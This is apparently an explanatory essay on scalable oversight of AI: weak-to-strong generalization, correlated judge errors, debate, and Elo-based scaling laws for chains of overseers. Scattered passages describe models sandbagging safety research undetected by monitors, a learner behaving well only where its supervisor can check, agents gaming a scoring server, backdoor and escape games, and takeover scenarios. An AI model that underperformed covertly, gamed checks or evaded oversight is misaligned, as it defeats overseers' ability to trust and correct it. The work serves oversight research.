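An easy way to get a judge slightly ahead of the learner is to use a newer or larger model from the same family. Whether this works depends on how many mistakes the two models share. Suppose the learner answers 90% of questions correctly and the judge 92%. If their mistakes are independent, the judge knows the right answer to about nine in ten of the questions the learner gets wrong. If the judge's mistakes are all among the learner's, and it gives the same wrong answers, the same two-point lead lets it catch only two in ten.

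Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of shared mistakes. It builds on an earlier measure that counts how often two models are both right or both wrong and then adjusts for chance:

$$\kappa=\frac{\text{observed agreement}-\text{chance agreement}}{1-\text{chance agreement}}.$$

A learner that is 90% accurate and a judge that is 92% accurate would both be right or both be wrong on 83.6% of questions by chance. If all of the judge's mistakes are among the learner's, this rises to 98%, and κ is about 0.88. If their mistakes are independent, κ is zero. The new measure also counts different wrong answers as disagreement and accounts for each model's confidence.

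The researchers had nine models judge answers from 39 models to difficult questions, without an answer key. Judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen judge marked 71% of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model's answers correct, but only 67% of a 70-billion-parameter Llama model's. On a multiple-choice version of the test, the Llama model did better, with 51% correct against the smaller Qwen model's 41%.

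Accuracy explains part of the relationship, since good models tend to be similar. After Goel and colleagues adjusted for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and score was still between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models favour their own outputs, so some developers avoid using a model to judge itself. These results suggest that a different model used as the judge may also be biased if it makes similar mistakes.

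A judge from another company may still make the same mistakes as the learner. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in the same group. The more capable models made more similar mistakes, even after the adjustment for chance. If this trend continues, a stronger judge may be better at most tasks but share more of the learner's remaining blind spots. The study shows correlations, and the researchers had no way to make models less similar without changing how capable they were.

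A model can also pass traits to a related model through data that seem unrelated to those traits. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues instructed a model to like owls and had it write lists containing only numbers. When they trained a second model with the same base model on the lists, it became more likely to name the owl as its favourite animal. The effect generally disappeared when the two models had different base models. If a learner trains on text from an overseer that shares its base model, it could therefore acquire a fault that the overseer also has and is less likely to notice for that reason.

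A judge also depends on what the learner's work and reasoning reveal. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its monitors mostly missed cases where a model did worse work without saying so. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning.

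Being similar to the learner helps a teacher more than a judge, because a teacher's text should be close to what the learner might have written itself. A judge doesn't have to write anything the learner can imitate, and sharing the learner's mistakes harms a judge more than a teacher.

A developer could therefore use a model closely related to the learner as a teacher, to write training examples, and an unrelated, more capable model to judge the results. The teacher should still not be too similar to the learner, since Goel and colleagues found that learners gained more from teachers whose mistakes differed from their own. But as capable models come to share more mistakes, developers may find it harder to choose an independent judge among them and may have to rely more on people, experiments and programs to check the work.

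## What can a supervisor weaker than the learner still teach?

Once a learner is more capable than every person and model available to supervise it, the ability gap is negative. The supervisor will sometimes give it wrong answers and will fail to recognise some right ones. The learner may still improve, because a model can have knowledge that it doesn't yet use. For example, a language model that has only been pretrained may have read thousands of film reviews, yet answer a question about one with more questions. Even an unreliable supervisor can teach it that the task is to decide whether the reviewer liked the film. The signal gap is then positive, even though the ability gap is negative, because the supervisor's labels are better than the learner's current answers but worse than the answers it could give.

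### Weak labels for a strong student

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI by having small models supervise large ones. The small models stood in for people, and the large ones for future models that outperform people. For each task, the researchers did three things:

1. They trained a small model on true labels, then had it label new examples.
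2. They trained a large model on those labels, mistakes included.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on true labels, to estimate the best it could do.

Weak-to-strong generalization occurs when the large model from the second step outperforms the small model that supervised it. The researchers measured it by the performance gap recovered:

$$\text{PGR}=\frac{\text{student's score}-\text{supervisor's score}}{\text{score with true labels}-\text{supervisor's score}}.$$

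Suppose the supervisor answers 60% of questions correctly, the student reaches 75% after training on its labels, and the same student would reach 90% with true labels. The student gained 15 points out of a possible 30, so the recovery is 0.5. A student that copied its supervisor perfectly would have a recovery of zero.

The models came from the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much pretraining compute as the smallest. The tasks were 22 sets of language questions with two possible answers, chess puzzles in which the model had to find the best move, and reward modelling, in which it predicted which of two chatbot responses a person would prefer.

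| Task | Recovery with plain training | Effect of a larger student | Effect of intermediate models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language questions | Over 20% at the widest gaps, often over 50% for the largest students | Recovery rose | Small improvement |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% at some small gaps | Recovery fell | Clear improvement |
| Reward modelling | Usually about 10%, almost never over 20% | Little change | No improvement |

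Students outperformed their supervisors in nearly every pairing. Widening the gap with a smaller supervisor lowered recovery on both language questions and chess. Widening it with a larger student raised recovery on language questions but lowered it on chess, where the student's extra size helped a lot with true labels but little with weak ones.

The poor result on reward modelling matters most for oversight, because developers use reward models to judge other models during training. Training the student beforehand to predict the text of the conversations, without showing it which responses people preferred, raised recovery by roughly 10 to 20 percentage points.

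On language questions, results improved much more when the training objective reinforced the student's confidence in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this change raised median recovery from about 25% to nearly 80%, but it made results slightly worse for smaller students. The method helped most where the ability gap was widest, which counts against the idea that a weak supervisor can teach only a student slightly stronger than itself.

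### One large step or several small ones?

Burns and colleagues also compared training a student in one large step, directly on the smallest model's labels, with training the same student through several small steps, which they call bootstrapping. In bootstrapping, the smallest model labels examples for a slightly larger model, which trains on them and then labels examples for the next. Each test used two models between the smallest model and the final student, so the chain had three rounds of training.

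On chess puzzles, the intermediate models helped, especially with the largest students. Accuracy kept rising with student size, whereas it levelled off when the researchers trained students directly. In preliminary tests on language questions the gains were small, and on reward modelling there were none. The researchers think this difference makes sense because chess was the only task on which recovery fell as the gap widened.

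A chain can also lose something at every step. Suppose four models would score 40%, 55%, 70% and 85% if trained on true labels, and each student recovers 30% of the gap between its supervisor's score and its own score with true labels. The second model then reaches 44.5%, the third about 52% and the fourth 62%. A single step from the first model to the fourth would do equally well if it recovered 49% of the gap. The largest students often recovered more than that on language questions, so a chain could add little. On chess, a single step from the smallest supervisors recovered almost nothing, so a chain could add much more.

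The chess result is direct evidence that a small ability gap can be better than a large one when the supervisor is the weaker model. But the advantage was clear on only one of three tasks, and the experiment measured how well the final model plays chess, not whether it behaves as an overseer intends.

### Why would a student outdo its supervisor?

One reason is that the student already knows much of what it needs. On many language tasks, giving the largest models five correct examples in the prompt worked about as well as fine-tuning them on true labels. Burns and colleagues also tested how well a simple classifier could read the right answer from a model's internal state. Its accuracy was 72% on an ordinary pretrained model and 78% on one first fine-tuned on weak labels. Full fine-tuning on true labels reached 82%. Training on the weak labels made the right answer easier to find inside the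 model, even though those labels contained many mistakes.

The other reason is that some mistakes are hard to copy. Suppose the true values of four houses are 1, 2, 3 and 4, in order of size, and a weak supervisor estimates them as 2, 1, 2 and 5. The student can only fit a straight line, and the line closest to the four estimates passes exactly through 1, 2, 3 and 4. The student gets every house right although its supervisor got every house wrong, because no straight line fits this pattern of errors. If the supervisor had instead overvalued each house by 1, its estimates of 2, 3, 4 and 5 would have fallen on a straight line, and the student would have copied every error.

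Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, proved a general version of this result. They measure error as the average squared difference from the truth. The misfit is the average squared difference between the trained student's answers and its supervisor's labels. Under their assumptions,

$$\text{student's error}\le\text{supervisor's error}-\text{misfit}.$$

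In the first house example, the supervisor's error is 1 and the misfit is 1, so the student's error has to be zero. In the second, the misfit is zero, so the theorem doesn't guarantee any improvement.

The proof treats the functions the student could learn as a region, with the truth inside it and the supervisor's labels outside. Training moves the student to the point in the region nearest those labels. If the region is convex, meaning it contains the straight line between any two of its points, the lines from the student's point to the labels and to the truth meet at a right angle or wider. By Pythagoras' theorem, the squared distance from the labels to the truth is then at least the squared distance from the student to the labels plus the squared distance from the student to the truth.

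The assumptions roughly hold when developers train only the last layer of a pretrained model, provided that some setting of that layer comes close to the truth. In experiments, Charikar and colleagues found that the student's gain closely matched the misfit. *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss* (Mulgund and Pabbaraju, 2025) extended the result to classification, where the student chooses among categories.

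Disagreement with the supervisor is therefore a good sign only when the student was trained to match the supervisor's labels and could not. A student can also disagree because it has learned badly. With enough training, a student flexible enough to fit every label would copy the supervisor completely.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) explains how a student can use similar examples to correct its supervisor's errors. Suppose the supervisor is a crude rule that labels a review positive if it contains "incredible" and negative if it contains "horrible". It will mislabel a review that calls a film an incredible waste of time. If the student's representation places that review near many others that the rule correctly labelled negative, the student can't easily fit the mistake without getting some of the others wrong. The student can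 also label reviews that contain neither word. But a student that only counts words could reproduce the rule exactly and gain nothing, so the result depends on how the student represents the text.

Burns and colleagues found that larger students reproduced fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller students did. But students agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they must have copied some errors. When a student was much stronger than its supervisor, its true accuracy often rose at first and then fell before the student had seen every label once. Stopping at the best moment would have raised recovery by about 15 points on language questions and 5 on reward modelling, but finding that moment requires true labels.

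More data may not overcome the bias in weak labels. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) proves that, in its mathematical framework, a model trained on weak labels does not converge on the truth even with unlimited examples, because the bias remains. The student can also lose its advantage over the supervisor when the kind of data changes. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) reports that the student did worse than its supervisor on 11 of 19 kinds of image corruption.

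### Learning from the difference between two weak models

A student can avoid copying a weak supervisor's mistakes if it learns from the difference between two weak models. Geng and colleagues did this with pairs of answers, and two papers from July 2026 did it with the probabilities models assign to each token.

Feng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation*, compare a small model before and after reinforcement learning. Their 7-billion-parameter student already scored 56.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, while the small model, with 1.5 billion parameters, scored only 51.3% even after reinforcement learning. When the student imitated the small model, its score fell to about 50%. The researchers then rewarded the student for each token according to

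$$\log \pi_{\text{after}}(x)-\log \pi_{\text{before}}(x),$$

where π is the probability that the small model gives to token x after and before its reinforcement learning. The student's score rose to 63.1%. A 4-billion-parameter student that started even further ahead, at 72.5%, reached 77.6%.

The subtraction removes the tendencies the small model had before reinforcement learning, including many of its weaknesses, and keeps what the training changed. That training relied on a program that could check answers, so the method makes good feedback easier to reuse but does not provide feedback on problems that nobody can check.

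Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Weak-to-Strong On-Policy Distillation*, add the difference to the student's own predictions. A language model gives each possible token a score, called a logit, and converts the scores into probabilities. The researchers build an artificial teacher with the scores

$$z_{\text{teacher}}=z_{\text{student}}+\alpha\,(z_{\text{better}}-z_{\text{worse}}),$$

where "better" and "worse" are two small models and α sets how much of their difference to add. The student's part comes from a frozen copy of the original student.

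This can help even when both small models are wrong. Suppose only two tokens are plausible, and the student gives the right one a probability of 50%, the better small model 27%, and the worse one 5%. Both small models prefer the wrong token, but the better one prefers it less. With α = 1, the teacher gives the right token about 88%.

The student had 8 billion parameters and averaged 17.0% on four mathematics tests before training. The researchers tried three pairs of small models.

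| Better model | Worse model | Better model's own average | Student's average after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B after reinforcement learning | 4B before it | 48.8% | 51.8% |
| 4B | 0.6B | 14.9% | 23.0% |
| 4B with a correct hint | 4B with a wrong hint | 14.9% (without hints) | 18.4% |

In the first row, the better model was smaller than the student but far better at mathematics, so the ability gap was positive. The second row does show weaker supervision, because both small models scored below the student. That pair raised the student's average on three programming tests from 57.6% to only 58.8%.

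Yu and colleagues also varied α with the first pair of models, which changes the signal gap but not the supervisors or the student. A small α barely helped, a moderate one worked best, and a large one lowered scores on most tests. The researchers suspect that a large α puts the teacher too far from what the student would write. But a large α also magnifies any errors in the difference between the small models, so distance may not be the only cause.

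### How much of the gap can researchers recover?

The highest published recovery came from AI agents that searched for better training methods. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had the agents train a model to predict which chatbot response people prefer, a task similar to the one on which Burns and colleagues had seen the lowest recovery. The supervisor had 0.5 billion parameters and the student 4 billion. Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached a recovery of 0.23. Nine agents running Claude Opus 4.6 then reached 0.97 in five days, at a total cost of about $18,000.

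One of their methods, with a recovery of 0.93, required surprisingly little from the supervisor. It looked inside the student for a direction that gave opposite results when the two responses swapped places. Such a direction sorts responses into two groups but doesn't indicate which group is better. The method settled this by choosing the interpretation that agreed with most of the supervisor's labels. If the direction is right, a supervisor that is correct only 55% of the time would choose the right interpretation from 1,000 independent labels with a probability of about 99.9%. (The method also used the weak labels to train the student further.)

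The agents could submit predictions as often as they liked to a server that scored them against true labels, so information about the right answers shaped the choice of method. Developers would lack this help with a model that outperforms everyone. Some agents also found ways to score well without learning from the supervisor. On mathematics, one found that the most common answer to a problem was usually correct and had the student choose it. The researchers detected and disqualified such entries.

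The methods transferred unevenly. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one recovered 0.94 of the gap on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, while the second best recovered 0.75 on mathematics but made programming performance worse. When Wen and colleagues tried one of the leading methods on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, the improvement was half a point, which could have been chance. They tested only a simple way of reading the model's preferences, so a better version might work. For now, the recovery of 0.97 is a result for one pair of small models on one task.

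### Can training on easy tasks prepare a model for hard ones?

Another approach, called easy-to-hard generalization, is to give the learner reliable labels on tasks that people can judge and hope that what it learns carries over to tasks they can't. The supervisor may know far less than the learner, but it only has to label tasks within its own ability.

*Easy-to-Hard Generalization* (Sun, Yu and colleagues, 2024) tested this on MATH, a collection of competition problems with five levels of difficulty, treating levels 1 to 3 as easy and levels 4 and 5 as hard. Models trained only on solutions to easy problems did almost as well on the full range as models trained on all five levels. With the better set of solutions, a 34-billion-parameter model scored 32.2% after training on easy problems and 35.4% after training on all five levels.

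The researchers expected judging to transfer from easy problems to hard ones better than solving does. They trained reward models on easy problems to assess each step of a solution, then used them to choose among many attempts. This also improved results on the hard problems, and a 7-billion-parameter judge improved the selection of answers from a 34-billion-parameter solver. A judge much smaller than the learner can therefore be useful, at least for choosing among finished answers.

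Training a 7-billion-parameter model against such a judge raised its overall accuracy from 28.8% to 34.0%, slightly above the previous best result for models trained on all levels. The gain was much larger on easy problems, where accuracy rose from 44.1% to 53.8%. On hard problems it rose only from 14.9% to 16.0%, or about three more problems out of 260.

In *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) used a finer scale of difficulty and found less transfer. They estimated the difficulty of each question in six datasets from the results of more than 4,000 language models, and divided each dataset into ten groups by difficulty. They then trained models on one group at a time and tested them on the others. Models improved most on groups close in difficulty to the one they had trained on. They improved less on more distant groups, and sometimes did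 worse than before training.

This supports small steps in difficulty, whatever the supervisor's ability. It also suggests why earlier studies found more transfer. Human ratings of difficulty were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for models, so the "hard" questions in those studies may have included many that were easy for models. Human ratings still matter for oversight, because people must be able to judge the training examples. Kordi and colleagues trained models only to copy correct answers, so their results don't show how well judges transfer.

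Easy-to-hard training can also be combined with weak labels. In *EnsemW2S*, Agrawal, Ding and colleagues (2025) trained a series of weak models on easy questions, each focused on what the earlier ones had got wrong. The models then voted on answers to hard questions, and a stronger student learned from those answers. The student's accuracy rose by at most 3.2%, so pooling weak supervisors helped only a little.

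All these experiments measured success using an answer key for the hard tasks. Bowkis and colleagues point out that on the tasks that most need oversight, developers can't confirm that training on an easier substitute has worked unless they first get better at judging the real task. A model that learns to write good essays, which people can judge, may still be poor at assessing whether another model is safe.

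### How can a weaker judge get more help?

Developers can help a weak supervisor judge more, instead of relying on the learner to generalise from what the supervisor can already judge. Ajeya Cotra proposed sandwiching in 2021, which measures how well non-experts do with a model's help. When Bowman and colleagues tried it in 2022, people who discussed difficult questions with an unreliable language model gave substantially better answers than either unaided people or the model alone. Burns and colleagues note that their experiment resembles sandwiching, with a small model in place of the non-expert.

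In debate, which Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge decides which is right. The opposing model has a reason to point out the flaw in a long argument, so the judge doesn't have to find it. Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 with questions about stories that the debaters could read and the judges could not. Language models judging a debate chose the right answer 76% of the time, compared with 48% without help. Human judges chose it 88% of the time, compared with 60% without help. When the researchers made the debaters more persuasive, for example by picking the most convincing of several draft arguments, the judges became more accurate. This suggests a wider ability gap between debaters and judge need not make the judge less accurate if the debaters are evenly matched.

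Those judges lacked information more than ability, and the debaters could quote the story to them. Kenton and colleagues tested weaker models as judges on a wider range of tasks, also in 2024. Debate helped when the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. Results were mixed, compared with letting the judge answer alone, on tasks such as mathematics and logic, where the judge had the same information but was less capable.

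A dishonest debater may also make an argument so complicated that its opponent can't find the flaw in a reasonable time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* proposes rules under which an honest debater can win without doing much more work than a dishonest one. The guarantee is mathematical and depends on assumptions about how stable the arguments are.

Developers can also train the learner to write answers that a weaker checker can follow. Kirchner and colleagues did this in 2024 with grade-school mathematics. They trained a small model, the checker, to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, and a larger model to write solutions in two roles. In the helpful role, the larger model earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the checker. In the other, it earned rewards for incorrect solutions that did. Over several rounds, the checker became harder to fool, and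 the helpful solutions became easier for people to check in a limited time. Training only for correct answers had made solutions harder to follow.

The model trained to write clearer solutions solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct. The experiment also produced a prover whose incorrect solutions people found harder to detect, so the training method's value for oversight depends on developers knowing which kind of prover they have.

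### What changes when the supervisors are people?

A learner may surpass a supervisor more easily when the supervisor is a small model than when it is a person. A large language model has been trained on an enormous amount of human writing, so it can probably predict what a person would say, including the mistakes. It has had little comparable training on the mistakes of a particular small model. Burns and colleagues warn that the large models in their experiments, which were supervised by small ones, may therefore have copied fewer errors than a future model would copy from people.

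Human labels also don't fully determine what a model learns. Suppose people label only questions they can answer correctly. A model that gives true answers and a model that gives whatever answer a person would believe will both fit every label. They differ only on questions people get wrong, which are the ones the developers wanted help with, so more labels of the same kind would not distinguish them. Using several supervisors helps only if they make different mistakes, and neither people nor capable models can be relied on to do that.

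Burns and colleagues' experiments may also be too optimistic because the text their models read in pretraining probably showed people giving good answers to questions much like those in the tests. A model that surpasses people would have abilities that no human text demonstrates, and these may be harder to draw out. In one encouraging case outside language, the researchers used AlexNet, an early image classifier, to supervise newer vision models that had learned from images without labels, and these models did much better than AlexNet.

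None of these students had a reason to resist their supervisors. If a learner had such a reason and could tell which answers its supervisor could check, it might behave well on those and differently on the rest. The weak labels would then do nothing to correct it. Training the student to trust its own predictions over its supervisor's labels could make this worse. That method raised recovery on language questions because the student was usually right when the two disagreed, but in a model with the wrong aims it would strengthen those aims too.

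## Can many small steps carry oversight up to much stronger models?

In the chess experiments of Burns and colleagues, a chain of intermediate models helped a weak supervisor teach a much stronger student. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan that relies on a similar chain to pass on trust instead of chess skill, with each trusted model helping to check a slightly stronger successor. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, call this nested scalable oversight and calculate how likely such a chain is to succeed. At every step, the overseer is weaker than the model it oversees, unlike in iterated amplification.

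### How likely is a chain to hold?

Engels and colleagues treat each step as a game between an overseer and a model trying to defeat oversight. They rate the players on the Elo scale, as in Go, so a lead of d points gives a 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) chance of winning. Equal players each win 50% of the time, and a player 400 points ahead wins about 91% of the time.

Each model has a rating for general ability, one for how well it plays as overseer, and one for how well it plays against an overseer. Engels and colleagues assume that both game ratings are flat while a model is too weak to play at all, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once the model plays as well as possible. In tic-tac-toe, for example, two perfect players always draw, even if one has greater general ability. Language models showed all three phases in a simple counting game.

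Suppose each extra point of general ability adds one point to both game ratings, which is the easiest case to work out. Let a be the overseer's built-in advantage, the number of points by which it outrates an opponent of the same general ability. This advantage could be large if the opponent has to get many things right while the overseer only has to notice one mistake. Let D be the distance in general ability from the first overseer to the final model, and suppose developers cover it in n equal steps.

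In each game, the overseen model is D/n points ahead in general ability, so the overseer's lead in the game is a − D/n. The lead is the same at every step because both ratings rise together. The chain fails if any step fails, so the chance of success is the chance of winning one game, multiplied by itself n times:

$$P=\left(1+10^{(D/n-a)/400}\right)^{-n}.$$

The table applies this formula to an overseer with a large advantage and to one with none.

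| Steps | One step, a = 800 and D = 800 | Whole chain | One step, a = 0 and D = 400 | Whole chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 9% | 9% |
| 2 | 91% | 83% | 24% | 6% |
| 5 | 97.5% | 88% | 39% | 0.9% |
| 20 | 98.8% | 78% | 47% | almost 0 |
| 100 | 99.0% | 35% | 49% | almost 0 |

Dividing the distance into five steps raises the chance of success from 50% to 88% when the overseer has a large advantage. Without an advantage, the overseer is more likely to lose than win each game, however small the steps, so each extra game adds another chance to lose.

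Even the favoured overseer does badly with a hundred steps. When it is strongly favoured, its chance of losing a game is close to 10^((s−a)/400), where s is the size of the step. There are D/s games, so the chance that the chain fails is roughly

$$\frac{D}{s}\cdot 10^{(s-a)/400}.$$

Smaller steps make each game easier but add more games. To find the best balance, take the logarithm and set its derivative with respect to s to zero:

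$$\frac{\ln 10}{400}-\frac{1}{s}=0,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{400}{\ln 10}\approx 174.$$

When a is large, the best step is about 174 points, regardless of D and the exact value of a. Covering a distance of 800 points would therefore take four or five steps. A player with a 174-point lead would win about 73% of games, so even the best step is a noticeable difference in ability.

Under the same approximation, a chain needs an advantage of about 1,240 points to have a 99% chance of covering 800 points. An advantage that large means losing to an equally able opponent about once in 1,250 games. Covering 4,000 points with the same reliability takes an advantage of about 1,520. Going five times as far therefore requires only 280 more points of advantage, which is the most encouraging feature of the model.

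But this holds only if the overseer's advantage stays constant as the models improve. Suppose overseen models gain 1.5 game points for each point of general ability while overseers gain only one. An 800-point advantage would disappear after 1,600 points of progress, and every later game would favour the model trying to escape oversight.

### What happened in four games?

Engels and colleagues had 14 language models play four oversight games, with each model taking both sides. They fitted straight lines to the ratings and used those lines to calculate the best number of steps and the chance of success for a model rated 400 points above the first overseer.

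| Game | What the overseer has to do | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success at 400 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Choose the right answer after two models argue opposite sides | Overseer | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Work out, as a group, which player is secretly hostile | Overseer | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Decide whether a program contains a hidden fault | Overseen model | 10.0% |
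| Wargames | Keep an AI system from escaping in a simulated company | Overseer | 9.4% |

Debate looks by far the best, but a judge that tossed a coin would be right 50% of the time in a single debate. The estimate is therefore only 1.7 points better than no judgement at all. In the other games, an overseer playing at random would almost never win. Success rates fall further as the gap widens. In a summary that the researchers posted online, also called *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, they say that success quickly drops to zero beyond a gap of about 1,000 points. (Debate presumably levels off near 50% instead.)

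In Backdoor Code, weak overseers start with a lead over their opponents, but the overseen models gain more from each point of general ability, so the lead shrinks. Two steps are best over a middle range of distances. Beyond that, a single step is best because later overseers would be at a disadvantage. The outlook may be slightly better than this implies. Although more capable models produced working faults more often, overseers were no worse at spotting them.

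These percentages are rough. The models' general ratings, taken from a public website where people vote on chatbot answers, ran from 1,103 to 1,377. A 400-point gap is wider than that 274-point range, so the estimates depend on the lines staying straight beyond the tested range. The models also played their hostile roles because a prompt told them to, and a model that developed its own reasons to resist might behave differently.

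Even a fairly reliable chain may not be enough if developers have to build a new one for every new family of models. Engels and colleagues point out that the chance of keeping control then falls exponentially with the number of chains. If each chain succeeds 90% of the time, the chance that seven chains all succeed is below half.

### Does one success earn full trust?

The researchers tested only single steps and calculated the result for a whole chain by assuming the steps are independent. They acknowledge that dependence between real steps could make errors compound or cancel.

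Correlated failures can make the chain more likely to hold. Suppose each of five overseers has a 2.5% chance of failing. The chain holds 88% of the time if the failures are independent, but 97.5% of the time if all five overseers share one blind spot and so fail together or not at all. The greater danger from shared blind spots is that they make each game harder to win. Goel and colleagues found that more capable models make more similar mistakes, which would reduce the overseer's advantage at every step.

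The analysis also assumes that a model becomes a fully trustworthy overseer once its own overseer has won. But none of the four games makes the overseen model trustworthy. A judge who picks the right side of a debate still doesn't know whether the debaters would make honest judges. An overseer that finds a hidden fault has good reason not to make the model that put it there the next overseer. Developers would have to retrain the model and test it again, and training against the same test can produce a model that passes without being any safer.

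If each newly promoted overseer is a little less dependable than the one before, fewer and larger steps are better. In the favourable case, with an 800-point advantage and 800 points to cover, five steps succeed 88% of the time. If each new overseer has 100 points less advantage than the last, that falls to 61%, while two or three steps succeed 77% of the time.

### Can developers keep the steps small?

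In an online exchange with Wei Dai about amplification, AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger argued that the steps can be small. Dai worried that training could exploit a flaw in the overseer even if the model never set out to do so, because training keeps whatever earns a high score. Hubinger replied that training changes a model slowly and continuously, so there should always be an earlier version that, once amplified, can oversee the current one. If something goes wrong, the overseer can search the saved versions for the last sound one and retrain from there. By halving the range each time, it could search a thousand versions with about ten checks.

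Dai wasn't convinced that training would always be gradual. He argued that people sometimes see where a line of thought is heading and jump to the end, so some learning algorithm must be able to do the same. Hubinger said he would be fairly surprised if future methods weren't smooth, but conceded that what an overseer should look for in each version was still a very open question. Small steps between versions are of little use if the overseer can't tell a sound version from an unsound one.

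Recent tests of hacking ability show how large the steps between released models can be. In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) described tests on a simulated company network with strong security and no deliberately planted way in (*GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, 2026). Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into the network in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. The network had taken five months to design, build and secure, and AISI's chief executive said they had expected it to hold much longer. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start.

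A test that nobody passes, followed by one that everybody passes, doesn't show how much ability has grown. Breaking into a network takes many steps in a row, so a moderate gain at each step can suddenly change the final result. On a 32-step task, a model that succeeds at each step 80% of the time will finish less than once in a thousand attempts, but one that succeeds 95% of the time will finish about one attempt in five. AISI saw something like this in April 2026 on an easier network with 32 steps. Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish, in three of ten attempts, but it averaged 22 steps, compared with 16 for the next best model.

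Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* measures the same change of generation more finely. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, success rose from 14% to 63% on easy hacking challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the hardest category. If each group of challenges were a single opponent of fixed strength, these gains would be worth roughly 410, 150 and 200 Elo points. The conversion is crude, and hacking skill is not general ability, but the figures suggest that one generation can be a bigger step than the 174 points that would best suit a strongly favoured overseer.

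This doesn't refute Hubinger, who was talking about successive versions within a training run, not the models a company releases. Developers could create smaller steps between two generations by testing saved versions or training models of intermediate size. They would have to pause for a serious assessment at each step, and competitors might not wait. The AISI result also raises the problem of keeping tests hard enough. If the next model passes a test every time, an overseer can't use that test to measure how far the model has advanced.

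### Could every step succeed and the chain still fail?

Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, argued that Christiano's early plan, ALBA, could go wrong even if no particular step failed. Suppose people start with a description of human happiness that is right in ordinary circumstances and in the few unusual ones they think to test. Each agent passes this goal to the next without distortion. Eventually one agent becomes powerful enough to take over and move the world into circumstances the description never covered. It then pursues the goal with disastrous results for people, and its overseer approves because it has the same goal.

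Armstrong asked when the agents had stopped being aligned. It could have been with the last agent, which did the damage, with the first, which already had the faulty goal, or even with the person who chose that goal. The goal stayed the same while the agents pursuing it became more powerful. He concluded that "aligned" has no clear meaning apart from an agent's capacity, so it makes little sense to talk of raising capacity while keeping an agent aligned.

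Christiano replied that the objection loses its force if "aligned" means that the agent is trying its best to do what people want. An agent that gave its successor a goal plainly at odds with human interests would no longer be trying its best. An aligned agent wouldn't need a complete account of human values, just as one person can try to help another without knowing exactly what they want. Christiano thought this would be true even if the one being helped were an alien.

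Christiano accepted that an agent could mean well and still fail, for example because it didn't know how to tell its successor to leave people in control, or because its training carried over badly to new situations. Armstrong said this last possibility probably summed up his whole objection. Christiano regarded it as a general problem of making machine learning reliable, one that would remain even with a perfect goal and that researchers could work on separately. Armstrong didn't think the two problems separate so neatly. Christiano's definition gives each overseer in a chain something to check other than a fixed goal, but judging whether a more capable agent is really trying to help may be harder than checking its answers.

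Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, doubted that good intentions would survive amplification. He imagined many people who each work for one day and pass messages to one another, with nobody understanding the whole project. Such a system could do something terrible even if everyone in it were decent, because their decency applies only to what they understand. He also asked how workers who knew only arithmetic in the morning and could learn only algebra by evening would invent an advanced method for training neural networks, unless they were blindly running a program smarter than themselves.

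Christiano agreed that aligned parts don't guarantee an aligned whole. He argued that harmful behaviour comes from particular kinds of optimization, such as a search for whatever will win approval. He hoped to build weak agents that don't optimize in these ways, combine them in ways that add capability without introducing such optimization, and repeat. If the combined system did introduce it, he said, they would face the original problem again. He thought the real disagreement was over how far people can divide intellectual work into small pieces, and he wanted to settle it by experiment.

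Yudkowsky also pointed out how hard it is to check that a system does what people asked and nothing else. It is easy to test whether a program solves a Rubik's cube, but harder to test whether it also does something unwanted. A perfect imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem because it would have only that person's properties. He wanted to know how quickly the guarantee would weaken as the imitation became less exact.

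Christiano said that he had never relied on perfect imitation. He was counting on a smarter overseer with insight into how the weaker agent thinks, and on ways to find the situations in which an agent is most likely to behave badly. He called both hard problems and said that if someone proved either impossible, he would be largely convinced that his approach was doomed. His answer requires the overseer to be smarter than the agent, but in the chain that Engels and colleagues describe, the overseer isn't smarter at any step unless something amplifies it first.

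### Do small errors grow over repeated rounds?

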